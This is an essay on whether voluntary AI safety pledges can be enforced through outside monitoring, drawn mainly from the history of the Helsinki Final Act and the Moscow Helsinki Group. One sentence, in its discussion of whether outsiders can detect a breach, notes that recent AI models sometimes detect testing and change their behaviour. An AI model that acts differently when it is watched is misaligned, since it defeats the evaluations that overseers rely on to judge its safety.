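# When voluntary AI safety pledges become enforceable through outside monitoring

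## What voluntary pledges, outside monitors and enforcement are

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that its maker had no legal duty to make. It carries no legal penalty of its own, and courts cannot enforce it as it stands. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have made several such pledges about safety, usually with a government as host. Governments have also made pledges to one another. The pledges include testing a model before release and withholding one that proves too dangerous.

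Voluntary pledges have a mixed record. Many barely change conduct. When seven American companies agreed to a list of AI commitments at the White House in July 2023, the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* that they might already be following most of them. Others last only until they become inconvenient. Google announced in 2018 that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but removed that commitment in 2025, according to *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* by the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford. Occasionally, a pledge without a legal penalty does change what powerful people do. The human-rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, were not legally binding, but citizens' groups and foreign governments used them to put real pressure on the signers.

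### Legal, political and voluntary promises

The injured party to a legally binding promise, such as one in a contract, licence condition or treaty, can take a breach to a court or regulator without first having to argue that the promise has legal force.

A politically binding promise is a promise between states that is not a treaty, but the signers accept that they must answer to one another for keeping it. States choose whether to make a treaty or a political promise, but they seldom announce which, so outsiders have to infer it. *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents* (Fastenrath, 1997) lists the clues they use, including whether the signers register the text with the United Nations, as the UN Charter requires for treaties. The signers of the Helsinki Final Act included a clause ruling out registration, which Fastenrath reads as a legal disclaimer. At the signing, the Italian prime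 minister, Aldo Moro, said the obligations had "no legal character" but rested on "political and moral responsibility". The participating states still call them politically binding, according to the Centre for European Reform's *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025).

In June 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, provisionally defined a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee's chair, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that the words "as such" allow for indirect effects. For example, the agreement may help to interpret a treaty or have binding effects under one participant's domestic law. The committee deliberately left private entities out of the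 definition.

A company's promise to a government is therefore voluntary and falls outside the category, even if heads of state attend the ceremony. In September 2026, six technology companies agreed at the White House to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the 2026 accord). President Trump called it "morally binding", as Joe Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase has no settled meaning in law or diplomacy.

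Legal status matters less in practice between states than one might think. Fastenrath finds that it matters chiefly in court and in deciding whether a state may lawfully retaliate by suspending duties of its own, and states rarely resort to either. Legal status matters much more between a company and the country where it does business, because courts and regulators are readily available there.

### Monitoring and enforcement

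A pledge has force when its maker takes into account the bad consequences of breaking it. It is enforceable when an identifiable party, such as a court, a regulator, a buyer or another government, can impose those consequences. A pledge is hollow when its makers behave much as they would have without it, so companies can fully keep a hollow pledge. If the 2023 signers were already doing most of what they promised, a high compliance score would be weak evidence that the pledge had force.

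Monitoring means finding out whether the maker has kept the pledge, and enforcement means penalizing the maker if it has not. People often confuse the two. In the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI, accountability has three parts: somebody can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can demand that the actor justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Monitoring supplies the information, and enforcement is the judgment.

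Monitoring and enforcement can each exist without much of the other. Rost cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of good information with slow judgment. Its inspectors identified Iranian non-compliance years before its board formally found Iran in breach in June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration has a milder version of the opposite problem. It can recall a medical device, but it relies heavily on manufacturers' reports to learn of problems with devices already on sale.

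Rost rated the AI companies' voluntary commitments "failing" on accountability, the lowest of four grades, because the companies report on themselves and no outside body can demand a justification or impose consequences. Rost designed the grading framework and applied it alone, and notes that other raters might differ. The grades also predate the 2026 accord, whose signers promised outside audits.

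### Five questions to ask of any pledge

The same five questions apply to a human-rights declaration, an industry code and an AI company's safety policy.

1. Is the promise precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach? Precision has nothing to do with legal status. A treaty that commits states merely to cooperate may create no concrete obligation, while several of the non-legal texts that followed Helsinki define duties exactly. AI pledges vary as widely. The signers of the 2026 accord promised "robust internal controls", and two honest people could disagree about whether a company has them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. That is a much sharper test, provided that somebody writes the thresholds down.

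2. Can an outsider learn of a breach? Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and look for traces of fissile material. Testing an AI model is harder: as Rost points out, a test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that none exists, and recent models sometimes detect that they are under test and adjust their behaviour. Many promises, however, concern the company's conduct (whether it ran a test, or published a report), and an outsider with the right access can check those in the ordinary way.

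3. Who hears of the breach, and can they act? Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release when developers let it. If a developer refuses, Rost found, no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Even a powerful audience has to be listening. Wildeford's defence of pledges leans on the threat of public outrage and government action, and Wildeford concedes that the threat depends on people and governments paying attention.

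4. What does the breach then cost? The 2026 accord contains no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Consequences can also come from outside the text. Shlomit Wagman, writing in Fortune (2026), held up the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, which combine expert review with real consequences for non-compliance. In Wagman's view they changed behaviour at scale without decades of treaty ratification, because the coalition behind them was wide enough to make evasion costly. Wagman helped to design and evaluate those standards, so the verdict deserves some discount.

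5. Can the promiser simply rewrite the promise? Google ended its weapons pledge on its own authority. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, in ways that some observers thought a weakening. Rost found no external body that could object. A text with many signers is harder for one of them to edit, and so is a promise that a legislature has copied into a statute.

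One weakness can make a pledge ineffective even if it is strong in other respects. For example, a precise and closely monitored pledge is worth little if whoever made it can withdraw it just before breaking it.

### Who watches, and what a breach can cost

An outside monitor is a person or body that the pledge-maker does not control and that checks whether it keeps its pledge. Citizens' groups are the least equipped, with few powers beyond publicity, though their members sometimes see breaches first-hand because they live with the results. Academics and research organisations work mostly from public documents. They usually produce a tracker, a published and regularly updated record or score of how far each signer has kept its pledge, which is limited to what the signers disclose. Auditors see inside the organisation they are judging, but that organisation often hires and pays them. An embedded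 evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's internal systems, staff or data, sees the most, but the developer can end that access unless a law guarantees it. Other governments may see less, but they are the only monitors here that routinely have the means to punish the breaches they find.

The consequences of breaking a pledge also differ in kind. Breaking any public pledge can damage a company's reputation, but the damage is slight if the public has forgotten the promise. Losing customers hurts more, if they care about the breach and can switch to another company.

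Pledges can indirectly lead to legal penalties, as Wildeford explains, drawing on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If pledges spread a precaution through an industry, judges may come to regard it as part of reasonable care, and a company that skipped it is then easier to sue. This only applies once somebody has been harmed.

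The remaining kind of penalty for breaking a promise is losing something that another party controls, such as market access, a contract or a technology. States accept nuclear inspections partly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Such a benefit can give a party reason to keep its promise even when it doesn't care about its reputation and no court has jurisdiction.

### The main AI pledges since 2023

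- July 2023, the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make safety promises to the Biden administration, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AI Safety Newsletter #16*.
- September 2023, second round: eight more companies sign up, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
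- October 2023, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct: the G7 governments issue a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI.
- November 2023, the Bletchley Declaration: governments at a British summit acknowledge the high risks of AI, a first step without enforceable rules in the judgment of Raluca Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*.
- May 2024, the Seoul commitments: sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks, policies saying which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a stated danger level. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
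- May 2024, the Seoul Ministerial Statement: 27 nations agree to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.
- February 2025, the Paris summit: Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 publish or update their frameworks, by Wildeford's count.
- September 2026, the 2026 accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign at the White House, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*.

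### The general case for and against

Pledges are easier to get than binding rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, told a panel that binding global frameworks for AI are essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Tech Policy Press, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Wildeford adds that good rules are hard to write in advance for a technology that nobody understands well. A pledge lets companies try a practice, and lawmakers can later adopt what worked. Airlines followed voluntary safety standards before American regulators wrote formal ones.

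Supporters of voluntary pledges want different things from them. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety (2023) hoped that the White House pledges would lead to binding measures. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) welcomed the 2026 accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation. A pledge that never becomes law would fall short of the Center's hopes but might still count as a success for Londono.

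Sceptics think pledges get in the way of rules. Csernatoni argues that summits producing voluntary declarations create a spectacle of governance, and that the symbolism obscures the need for enforceable rules. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Wildeford describes the companies' incentives as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company may be better off if all of them are careful, but a company that cuts corners while its rivals hold back gains speed and market share, so each has a reason to defect. Good intentions at the signing do not remove that reason, though a credible penalty could.

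Some voluntary pledges have become law, but only after many years. Between 1990 and 1992, at least fifteen years after the Helsinki commitments were made, Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Romania that made them legally binding between the parties. Aviation took decades, and Wildeford, who favours pledges as a first step, doubts there will be that much time with AI.

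Agreeing on enforcement while the companies are still negotiating could shorten the wait. In 2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer on condition that governments and civil society join the process and that the resulting standards be enforceable.

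Reports on the accord's prospects conflict. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn it into binding regulation. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. If Duball is right, it is hard to argue that the accord by itself forestalled a federal law, since none was close to passing. Critics can still make the more modest complaint that opponents of a law now have a signed document to point to when asked what the government is doing.

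## How monitors used the Helsinki Final Act from 1975 to 1991

### The bargain of 1 August 1975

The leaders of 35 states signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, after two years of negotiation in Geneva. They represented the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania and Andorra. The negotiations and the later follow-up meetings were called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The Soviet Union had been proposing a European peace treaty since 1954. By the 1970s, according to the Centre for European Reform, Moscow wanted Western governments to accept the post-war division of Europe as permanent, while those governments wanted to keep peaceful change possible.

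The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) gave each side wording it could use. The signers agreed to treat one another's frontiers as inviolable (Principle III), though they also accepted that states could change frontiers peacefully and by agreement (Principle I). In return, the West obtained a promise to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief (Principle VII). It also obtained the "third basket", the humanitarian part of a text that negotiators had sorted into three. The third basket was more concrete than Principle VII, with governments agreeing, for example, to look favourably on applications to visit relatives abroad and to improve conditions for foreign journalists.

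Dissidents found one sentence of Principle VII especially useful, in which the states accepted that every individual was entitled to "know and act upon his rights and duties" where human rights were concerned. A Soviet citizen who checked official conduct against the text could therefore point out that Moscow had agreed to this. Citizens could read the text because Eastern governments published it widely at home, according to *Implementation of the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1977), by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe (the US Helsinki Commission).

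Many people in the West nevertheless thought, with good reason, that Moscow had won real gains in exchange for unenforceable promises. No court could hear a complaint, and every CSCE decision needed the consent of all 35 states, so the Soviet Union could veto any finding against itself. The states had also promised in Principle VI not to intervene in one another's internal affairs, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told the summit that nobody should try to "dictate to other peoples" how to run their own. The Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, replied the same afternoon that frank criticism of torture and the oppression of dissidents had to be allowed. But by the Helsinki Commission's count, only 11 of the 35 speakers gave Principle VII, on human rights, more than passing notice.

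Soviet law was another obstacle. Article 70 of the Russian criminal code punished "anti-Soviet agitation" with up to seven years in prison and five years of internal exile (banishment to a remote part of the country). The Commission knew of no acquittal in a political case of this type since the prosecutions began in 1965.

### The Moscow Helsinki Group

Yuri Orlov was a physicist whom Soviet institutes refused to employ for political reasons. On 12 May 1976, in the Moscow flat of the Nobel peace laureate Andrei Sakharov, he told Western journalists that 11 people had formed a "Group to Assist the Implementation of the Helsinki Agreements in the USSR". It soon became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group. According to the Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981), the members chose the cooperative name to show loyalty to the authorities and a willingness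 to work with them if the authorities took their Helsinki promises seriously.

*Moscow Helsinki Group* (1976) reports the group's founding declaration. It appeared in the Chronicle of Current Events, an uncensored bulletin that dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand. The members said they would monitor compliance with Principle VII and the third basket. They would accept written complaints from Soviet citizens, keep the signed originals, and send summaries to the heads of all the signatory states and to the public. They would also collect other information and assess its reliability. In especially cruel cases, such as the removal of children from religious parents or forced psychiatric treatment, they would ask for an international commission to investigate on the spot if they could not do so themselves.

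The declaration also invited people in other signatory countries to form their own groups. Malva Landa joined the Soviet group but disagreed with this invitation, because the Soviet group would be working under fundamentally different conditions. She was soon proved right. On 15 May officers of the KGB, the Soviet security police, detained Orlov in the street and read him an official warning. The state news agency, TASS, announced it abroad under the headline "Warning to a Provocateur".

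Lyudmila Alexeyeva, one of the founders, later testified that the members organised the material that reached them and checked its reliability, and that they did not choose topics by their own tastes. In the first year, emigration came up most often, followed by prison conditions and the repression of dissent. A typical report set out the facts of a case, matched them to the Final Act and other texts the Soviet Union had accepted, and ended with a request to the signatory states.

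In the first report, the monitors argued that the sentence given to the jailed Crimean Tatar activist Mustafa Dzhemilev breached Principle VII and Principle VIII, which covers the self-determination of peoples. They expected Moscow to reply that the case was an internal affair, so they answered that objection in advance. They argued that Principle VI protected a state's laws and customs, but not a trial whose result the authorities had fixed beforehand.

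The Helsinki Group had trouble delivering its reports. It planned to make 35 copies of each and send them by registered post, one to Brezhnev and the rest to 34 embassies in Moscow. The Chronicle of Current Events recorded in *Helsinki Group Output, August 1976* (1976) that no embassy had acknowledged anything by August 1976. The members concluded that the letters never arrived and stopped using registered post after the first six reports, the second of which was about Soviet interference with international mail and telephone calls.

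Journalists spread the Group's findings better than the post did. That same August, a New Zealand newspaper published Peter Reddaway's account of them, *Russians still block mail, telephones*. The American stations Voice of America and Radio Liberty broadcast the news back into the Soviet Union. This foreign publicity brought the Group much of its evidence, as listeners who heard of the Group passed on complaints and some came to Moscow to look for a member in person.

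In November 1976, the KGB told the Soviet leadership that the Moscow Helsinki Group was counting on Western public opinion and, by Orlov's own account, was not trying to win support among the Soviet people. The KGB's report, which the Bukovsky Archive published as *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (2018), added that Orlov had pressed an American diplomat for official US recognition.

The Group's numbered reports run to No. 195, from September 1982, according to a list by the Chronicle of Current Events (2021). Editors compiling a 2006 collection could not find No. 21.

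Activists elsewhere formed companion groups, in Ukraine and Lithuania in November 1976 and in Georgia and Armenia the following year. In Czechoslovakia, more than 900 people eventually signed Charter 77, a human-rights declaration of January 1977. The signers had a stronger basis than the Final Act alone, because they could ask the state to obey its own laws. The government had quietly published two UN human-rights treaties in its law code in November 1976, which made them part of Czechoslovak law, as the historian Vilem Precan explains in the Commission's *The Right to Know, The Right to Act* (1978).

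### One report, from a Vilnius school to Washington

In 1976 the police in Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, summoned fifteen schoolboys because they were friends with Viktoras Petkus, a Catholic activist who had spent 14 years in camps and prisons. Petkus had been organising lessons in Lithuanian history. When seven of the boys returned to the Vienuolis school that September, they learned that it had expelled them in June. Their parents asked why and got confused and contradictory answers.

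At the end of October 1976, the Moscow Helsinki Group sent Alexeyeva to find out why a Lithuanian school had expelled a group of boys. *Events in Lithuania, December 1976* (1976), published in the Chronicle of Current Events, reports that she and the Lithuanian poet Tomas Venclova first visited the republic's education minister. The minister asked which organisation the Group was attached to, and seemed reassured to hear that a corresponding member of the Armenian Academy of Sciences led it. The minister said the boys had behaved in a way unworthy of Soviet schoolchildren, but that the school would have to supply the details. At the school, the head of studies and several teachers recalled misdeeds by every one of the boys, but could not say which had led to the expulsions or produce the minutes of the meeting that had decided on them. The minister then telephoned the school and, from the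 sound of the conversation, had now learned how to treat visitors from "Professor Orlov's group".

On 8 December 1976, Alexeyeva and Venclova signed the resulting report, the Moscow Helsinki Group's *On the exclusion of seven students from the Vienuolis middle school* (1976), which gives a different explanation for the expulsions. Police and KGB officers had asked the boys whether they went to church, whether they listened to Vatican radio and why they visited Petkus. The officers then pressed them to confirm slanders about Petkus and threatened to keep them out of university. Alexeyeva and Venclova judged that the school expelled the boys for refusing to confirm the slanders. They wrote only that there were "grounds to believe" the KGB had ordered the expulsions, which was fair because they had no document to prove it. Their best evidence was that the officials responsible could not offer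 a coherent alternative explanation. They called the case a clear violation of basic human rights but did not cite a numbered principle.

The US Helsinki Commission made that connection for them. It published a translation in June 1977, and its staff spoke to both authors. Alexeyeva had emigrated by then. The journal Lituanus reported that Venclova also testified to the Commission about conditions in Lithuania. On 1 August 1977, the Commission quoted the Vilnius report at length in a report to Congress, as an example of how Soviet authorities were treating Principle VII. The first international meeting to review the Final Act opened in Belgrade two months later, with members of the Commission in the American delegation.

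By the time Congress read about them, six of the boys had found places at other schools, but the seventh, Vytautas Bogusis, had not. The Commission suspected that the real offence was going to church and hanging a portrait of the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn on a bedroom wall. According to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Events in Lithuania, July-October 1977* (1977), police arrested Petkus at the Vilnius bus station on 23 August 1977 and detained a companion, Algirdas Masiulionis, whose name matches that of one of the seven boys.

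### How the findings reached people with power

Soviet dissidents helped bring about the Commission. Two weeks after the Helsinki summit, Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, met in Moscow with dissenters and Jewish activists who urged Americans to insist that the Soviet Union keep its commitments. Most American politicians had considered the Final Act a minor part of détente, the easing of tension between the blocs. After returning home, Fenwick co-sponsored the law that created the Commission in June 1976. Its members were six senators, six representatives and one official each from the State, Defense and Commerce departments.

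The monitors' reports now went to a Commission with money, staff and a legal duty to pay attention. In the first half of 1977 the Commission heard 56 witnesses at 14 public hearings. Its staff surveyed 1,035 recent Soviet emigrants, so it could check the monitors' claims about emigration against a much larger group. It also published three volumes of monitors' reports in English, the last of them *Reports of the Helsinki Accords Monitors in the Soviet Union* (1978). Congress's own auditors, the GAO (1985), later found that the Commission had become a principal Western source on Soviet and East European violations and had helped resolve numerous cases of divided families.

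Other governments kept records too. In October 1975 NATO members agreed that their officials could report on compliance before each ministerial meeting, and by late 1978 the officials were on their seventh report.

In 1978 the publisher Robert Bernstein founded Helsinki Watch, a private American organisation, with a $400,000 grant from the Ford Foundation, in large part to campaign for the imprisoned monitors. It first petitioned communist leaders directly, which achieved little, and then turned to Western politicians who might raise cases on its behalf. It also prepared reports for the second review meeting, in Madrid. In 1988 it merged with sister organisations covering other regions to form Human Rights Watch.

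At the review meetings, diplomats could put all this material to Soviet officials in person. The first meeting ran in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978. The Commission's *The Belgrade Followup Meeting to the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1978) reports that the Soviet side hoped to talk about future projects and finish quickly. Western diplomats spent eight weeks of preparatory talks securing an agenda that put the review of past conduct first. They also secured a rule that the meeting could not close until the states had set a date for the next one. The unanimity requirement let Moscow block any criticism in the final document, but it also helped the monitors, because Moscow could not remove Principle VII from the Final Act on its own.

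In Belgrade the American delegation raised the treatment of six people by name, five of them Helsinki monitors. Soviet delegates objected that even mentioning them was interference in internal affairs, but soon began attacking racism and economic injustice in the West. The Commission took this as a tacit admission that one signatory could discuss another's domestic conduct. That reading may be too generous, since the Commission's own members had taken part in the meeting and Soviet officials went on using the internal-affairs argument for years. Most sessions were closed to the public, and the concluding document recorded little more than that the states had exchanged views and disagreed.

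Most of the progress came outside the meeting's formal proceedings. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from an average of about 1,150 people a month in 1976 to about 1,800 during the meeting. The price of a Soviet exit visa fell from 400 roubles at the end of 1975 to 200. Bulgaria had settled 24 cases of divided families by February 1977, compared with two in 1974. The Commission credited the approaching review with many of these steps, though historians still dispute how much the Helsinki process caused.

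The Moscow Group had already warned that such gestures could be misleading. In its assessment of the Final Act's first year, it argued that the authorities were freeing a few famous prisoners while arresting people unknown abroad. It found the same pattern in emigration. In June 1976 the head of the Soviet visa office promised to follow the Final Act's clause on reuniting families, but Soviet law defined a family as a married couple and their unmarried children. Officials then began refusing applicants whose relatives abroad were not close enough, and they could cite the Final Act as the reason.

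The Madrid meeting lasted from November 1980 to September 1983, and a third meeting, in Vienna, ran from 1986 to 1989. The Centre for European Reform calls the review meetings of the first decade unproductive and says this changed when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

### What Moscow wanted, and whether human rights were the price

Moscow mainly wanted Western acceptance of the post-war borders, and it had that from the day of the signing. The signers also agreed to apply all ten principles "equally and unreservedly", so a Western diplomat could reasonably argue that Moscow was not entitled to keep the principle on frontiers and ignore the one on human rights. But the declaration contained no clause that let a state suspend one principle because another state had broken a different one, so Moscow could lock up a dissident without putting the borders back in question.

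Trade gave the West more leverage. Soviet commentators complained that the United States was violating the Final Act by denying their country most-favoured-nation status (the ordinary tariff terms given to most trading partners) and credits from the US Export-Import Bank. The chief obstacle was the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1974 American law that withheld both from communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress had passed it before the Final Act, and it did not cover the treatment of dissidents. A Soviet official could therefore estimate the trade benefits lost by refusing exit visas, but no one had specified a penalty for imprisoning Orlov.

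At Belgrade the Soviet Union also sought a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, a freeze on the membership of military alliances (which would have kept Spain out of NATO), and all-European conferences on energy, transport and the environment. Above all, it wanted to continue détente and preserve its standing as a respectable partner, which the monitors' reports threatened. In a 1976 analysis, the monitors wrote that Moscow had accepted the human-rights promises "in exchange" for political concessions, and that Western governments had begun, very tentatively, to ask it to keep those promises.

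### What monitoring cost the monitors

Soviet leaders discussed the harm from foreign criticism among themselves. In December 1975 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that there were 860 political prisoners and that the KGB had given preventive warnings to 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents despite the attention abroad, according to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016). A little over a year later the KGB reported that the Helsinki groups were doing the state "serious political damage", in a document that the Bukovsky Archive published as *Stopping Helsinki Groups* (2018). By this measure the pledge had gained some force, because Soviet leaders were weighing the damage from breaking it. They decided to limit that damage by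 silencing the people who reported the violations.

Police searched members' homes in the winter of 1976–77, and arrests began in February. By May 1977, according to the press report *Soviets stifle groups checking pact*, far fewer letters and visitors were reaching the Moscow Group, and people were reportedly being pulled off trains. Typewriters had also become hard to find. Two Ukrainian members, Mykola Rudenko and Oleksei Tykhy, were the first to stand trial. The trial was held in a factory in a small village, and the court kept even close relatives out for the first six days.

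| Monitor | Date of sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mykola Rudenko | mid-1977 | 12 years' loss of freedom |
| Oleksei Tykhy | mid-1977 | 15 years' loss of freedom |
| Yuri Orlov | May 1978 | 7 years in labour camps, 5 in internal exile |
| Vladimir Slepak | June 1978 | 5 years in internal exile |
| Anatoly Shcharansky | July 1978 | 3 years in prison, 10 in labour camps |
| Viktor Nekipelov | June 1980 | 7 years in labour camps, 5 in internal exile |
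| Tatiana Osipova | April 1981 | 5 years in labour camps, 5 in internal exile |
| Anatoly Marchenko | September 1981 | 10 years in labour camps, 5 in internal exile |

The charges varied. Shcharansky's included treason, and Slepak's was "malicious hooliganism". *Soviet Law and the Helsinki Monitors*, a report by the Commission's staff, examined 22 cases and concluded that the real offence in every case was open, non-violent dissent. The authorities pushed other members to emigrate. They stripped one founder, the former general Pyotr Grigorenko, of Soviet citizenship while he was abroad for medical treatment.

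New people joined the Moscow Helsinki Group for several years, but by the end of 1981 only three members were still free in the Soviet Union. The Group announced in September 1982 that it was closing. One of the three, the lawyer Sofia Kalistratova, was then 75 and facing prosecution. The Madrid meeting, for which the Group had been supplying evidence, was still under way. In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet authorities had effectively repressed open human-rights activity.

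Moscow released Orlov in 1986 as part of a deal over a spy scandal, before Gorbachev met President Reagan at Reykjavik. In 1990 the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled the conviction, ruling that Orlov had criticised state bodies for failing to comply with international human-rights agreements and that this was not a crime.

### Making the questions official

For most of this period, governments had no agreed procedure for getting an answer from Moscow about a prisoner. They could write a letter, which Soviet officials were free to ignore, or raise the case at the next review meeting, where Soviet delegates would object that it was an internal affair.

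The states changed this at the end of the Vienna meeting in 1989. Under the Vienna Mechanism, any signatory could put a human-rights question to any other, which undertook to reply. A government unhappy with the reply could ask for a meeting between the two countries, inform all the other signatories, or raise the matter at a CSCE conference. It needed nobody's permission for any of these steps, so the veto that had protected Moscow in Belgrade did not apply. The states later set a ten-day deadline for replies.

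The Vienna Mechanism still depended on governments' descriptions of their own conduct. The Moscow Mechanism, which 38 states agreed in Moscow in September and October 1991, added outside investigators. One state could ask another to invite up to three independent experts, chosen from a list to which all the signatories could nominate people. If the second state refused, or if the visit left the problem unresolved, the first could gather support from several other governments and have a separate team of rapporteurs appointed without the second state's consent. This provided a way to create the kind of international commission that the Moscow Helsinki Group had requested in 1976 to check the worst cases on the spot.

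At the same meeting, the states returned to the argument that Brezhnev and Palme had begun in 1975. They declared "categorically and irrevocably" that their human-rights commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating states" and not exclusively internal affairs of the country concerned. The declaration was politically binding, like the Final Act. The Soviet government accepted it less than three months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, at a meeting in Moscow, where the KGB had picked Orlov up off the street for trying to hold the government to its commitments.

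## How much Helsinki's monitors achieved, and why the commitments weakened again

By October 1991 the participating states had accepted much of what the Moscow Helsinki Group had asked for in 1976. Historians still disagree about how much credit the monitors deserve. The KGB had forced the Group to disband in 1982, and Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for making the Soviet concessions.

### Thomas and Snyder on why the promises mattered

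LeBlanc (2002) recalls in a review of *The Helsinki Effect* that most people in 1975 assumed the principle of non-intervention would prevail over the one on human rights. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said the Soviets could write the humanitarian provisions "in Swahili" for all the difference they would make (quoted in Pap, 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*).

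The political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, made the best-known case that Kissinger was wrong. It is a chain of three claims:

1. The Final Act transformed the agenda between East and West, so that human rights became a regular subject of diplomacy.
2. It gave opposition groups in the Eastern bloc a common platform around which they could mobilise.
3. The Helsinki norms thereby undermined one-party rule, and so contributed significantly to the largely peaceful changes of 1989 and to the end of the Cold War.

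Thomas drew on government and non-government sources and interviewed dozens of officials and activists from both sides. This evidence best supports the claim about the agenda. Andrei Zagorski traces the same change in a 2019 essay collection that Pap reviews. He writes that Western governments used to raise individual cases in confidential talks, and began naming them in public after the Carter administration changed American policy at the Belgrade meeting. The claim about one-party rule is much harder to establish, because a former dissident can testify that the Final Act was useful, but not that the government would have survived without it.

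The historian Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), gives more weight to people than to norms. She argues that a transnational network of activists made human rights a central element of East–West diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. Bloed (2023), in a review with the same title, says Western officials listened to the monitoring groups because the groups had information about abuses that government agencies lacked. Snyder calls the groups the "36th player" alongside the 35 states. Zagorski's findings suggest that their role was still limited. Private organisations gained no direct access to the CSCE, and even the later mechanisms gave individuals no right to submit a complaint, so the network always needed a government to speak for it.

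Much of Snyder's account concerns who passed what to whom, which historians can check in the archives. It is harder to tell whether Moscow gave way as a result. At the Vienna review meeting, which opened in 1986, Soviet diplomats proposed a human-rights conference in Moscow, and the Soviet authorities invited Helsinki Watch and the US Helsinki Commission to visit. Snyder sees the influence of those organisations behind the proposal. Bloed thinks Moscow may simply have been courting them to win support for an idea that Western delegations distrusted. He concludes that Snyder slightly overestimates the movement, although he admires her book and had little reason to play the movement down, having helped to establish the Netherlands Helsinki Committee.

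### Facts that fit badly

The timing is a problem for both accounts. According to the historian Douglas Selvage, whose chapter Pap summarises, the security services had crushed organised dissent across most of the Eastern bloc by 1980–82. The Moscow Group had been closed for more than two years when Gorbachev took power in 1985 and Soviet conduct began to change substantially.

Selvage also found that the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security police, could jail monitors at home but could not stop Western groups from lobbying, and that their governments needed Western economic help and arms-control agreements. East Germany approved tens of thousands of applications to emigrate in 1984, a year before Gorbachev took power. The historian Michael Cotey Morgan cites this as a case in which a communist government felt compelled to honour the Final Act, at least in part. He was answering critics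 of his history of the negotiations in an H-Diplo roundtable, *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020). If Selvage and Morgan are right, the pledge had some force before 1985, though mostly where the West had something to offer or withhold.

Another difficulty is that many Eastern dissidents already had a common platform before Helsinki, as Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark argue in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*. Soviet dissidents were invoking human rights by the late 1960s. In Poland, left-wing Catholics and disillusioned reform communists began looking for shared values after the authorities crushed the student protests of 1968. When Polish intellectuals tried to bring workers into the opposition in 1976, a year after Helsinki, they avoided the language of human rights and talked about problems in the workplace. Communist governments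 had also been promising their citizens rights for years. Bulgaria's party offered wider social and economic rights in return for higher productivity, and workers later held it to the offer.

These examples weaken the idea that Helsinki taught Eastern Europeans to demand rights. They weaken the claim about diplomacy less, because no foreign government had a recognised reason to take an interest when a Bulgarian worker quoted a party promise, whereas the Final Act gave 34 foreign governments such a reason.

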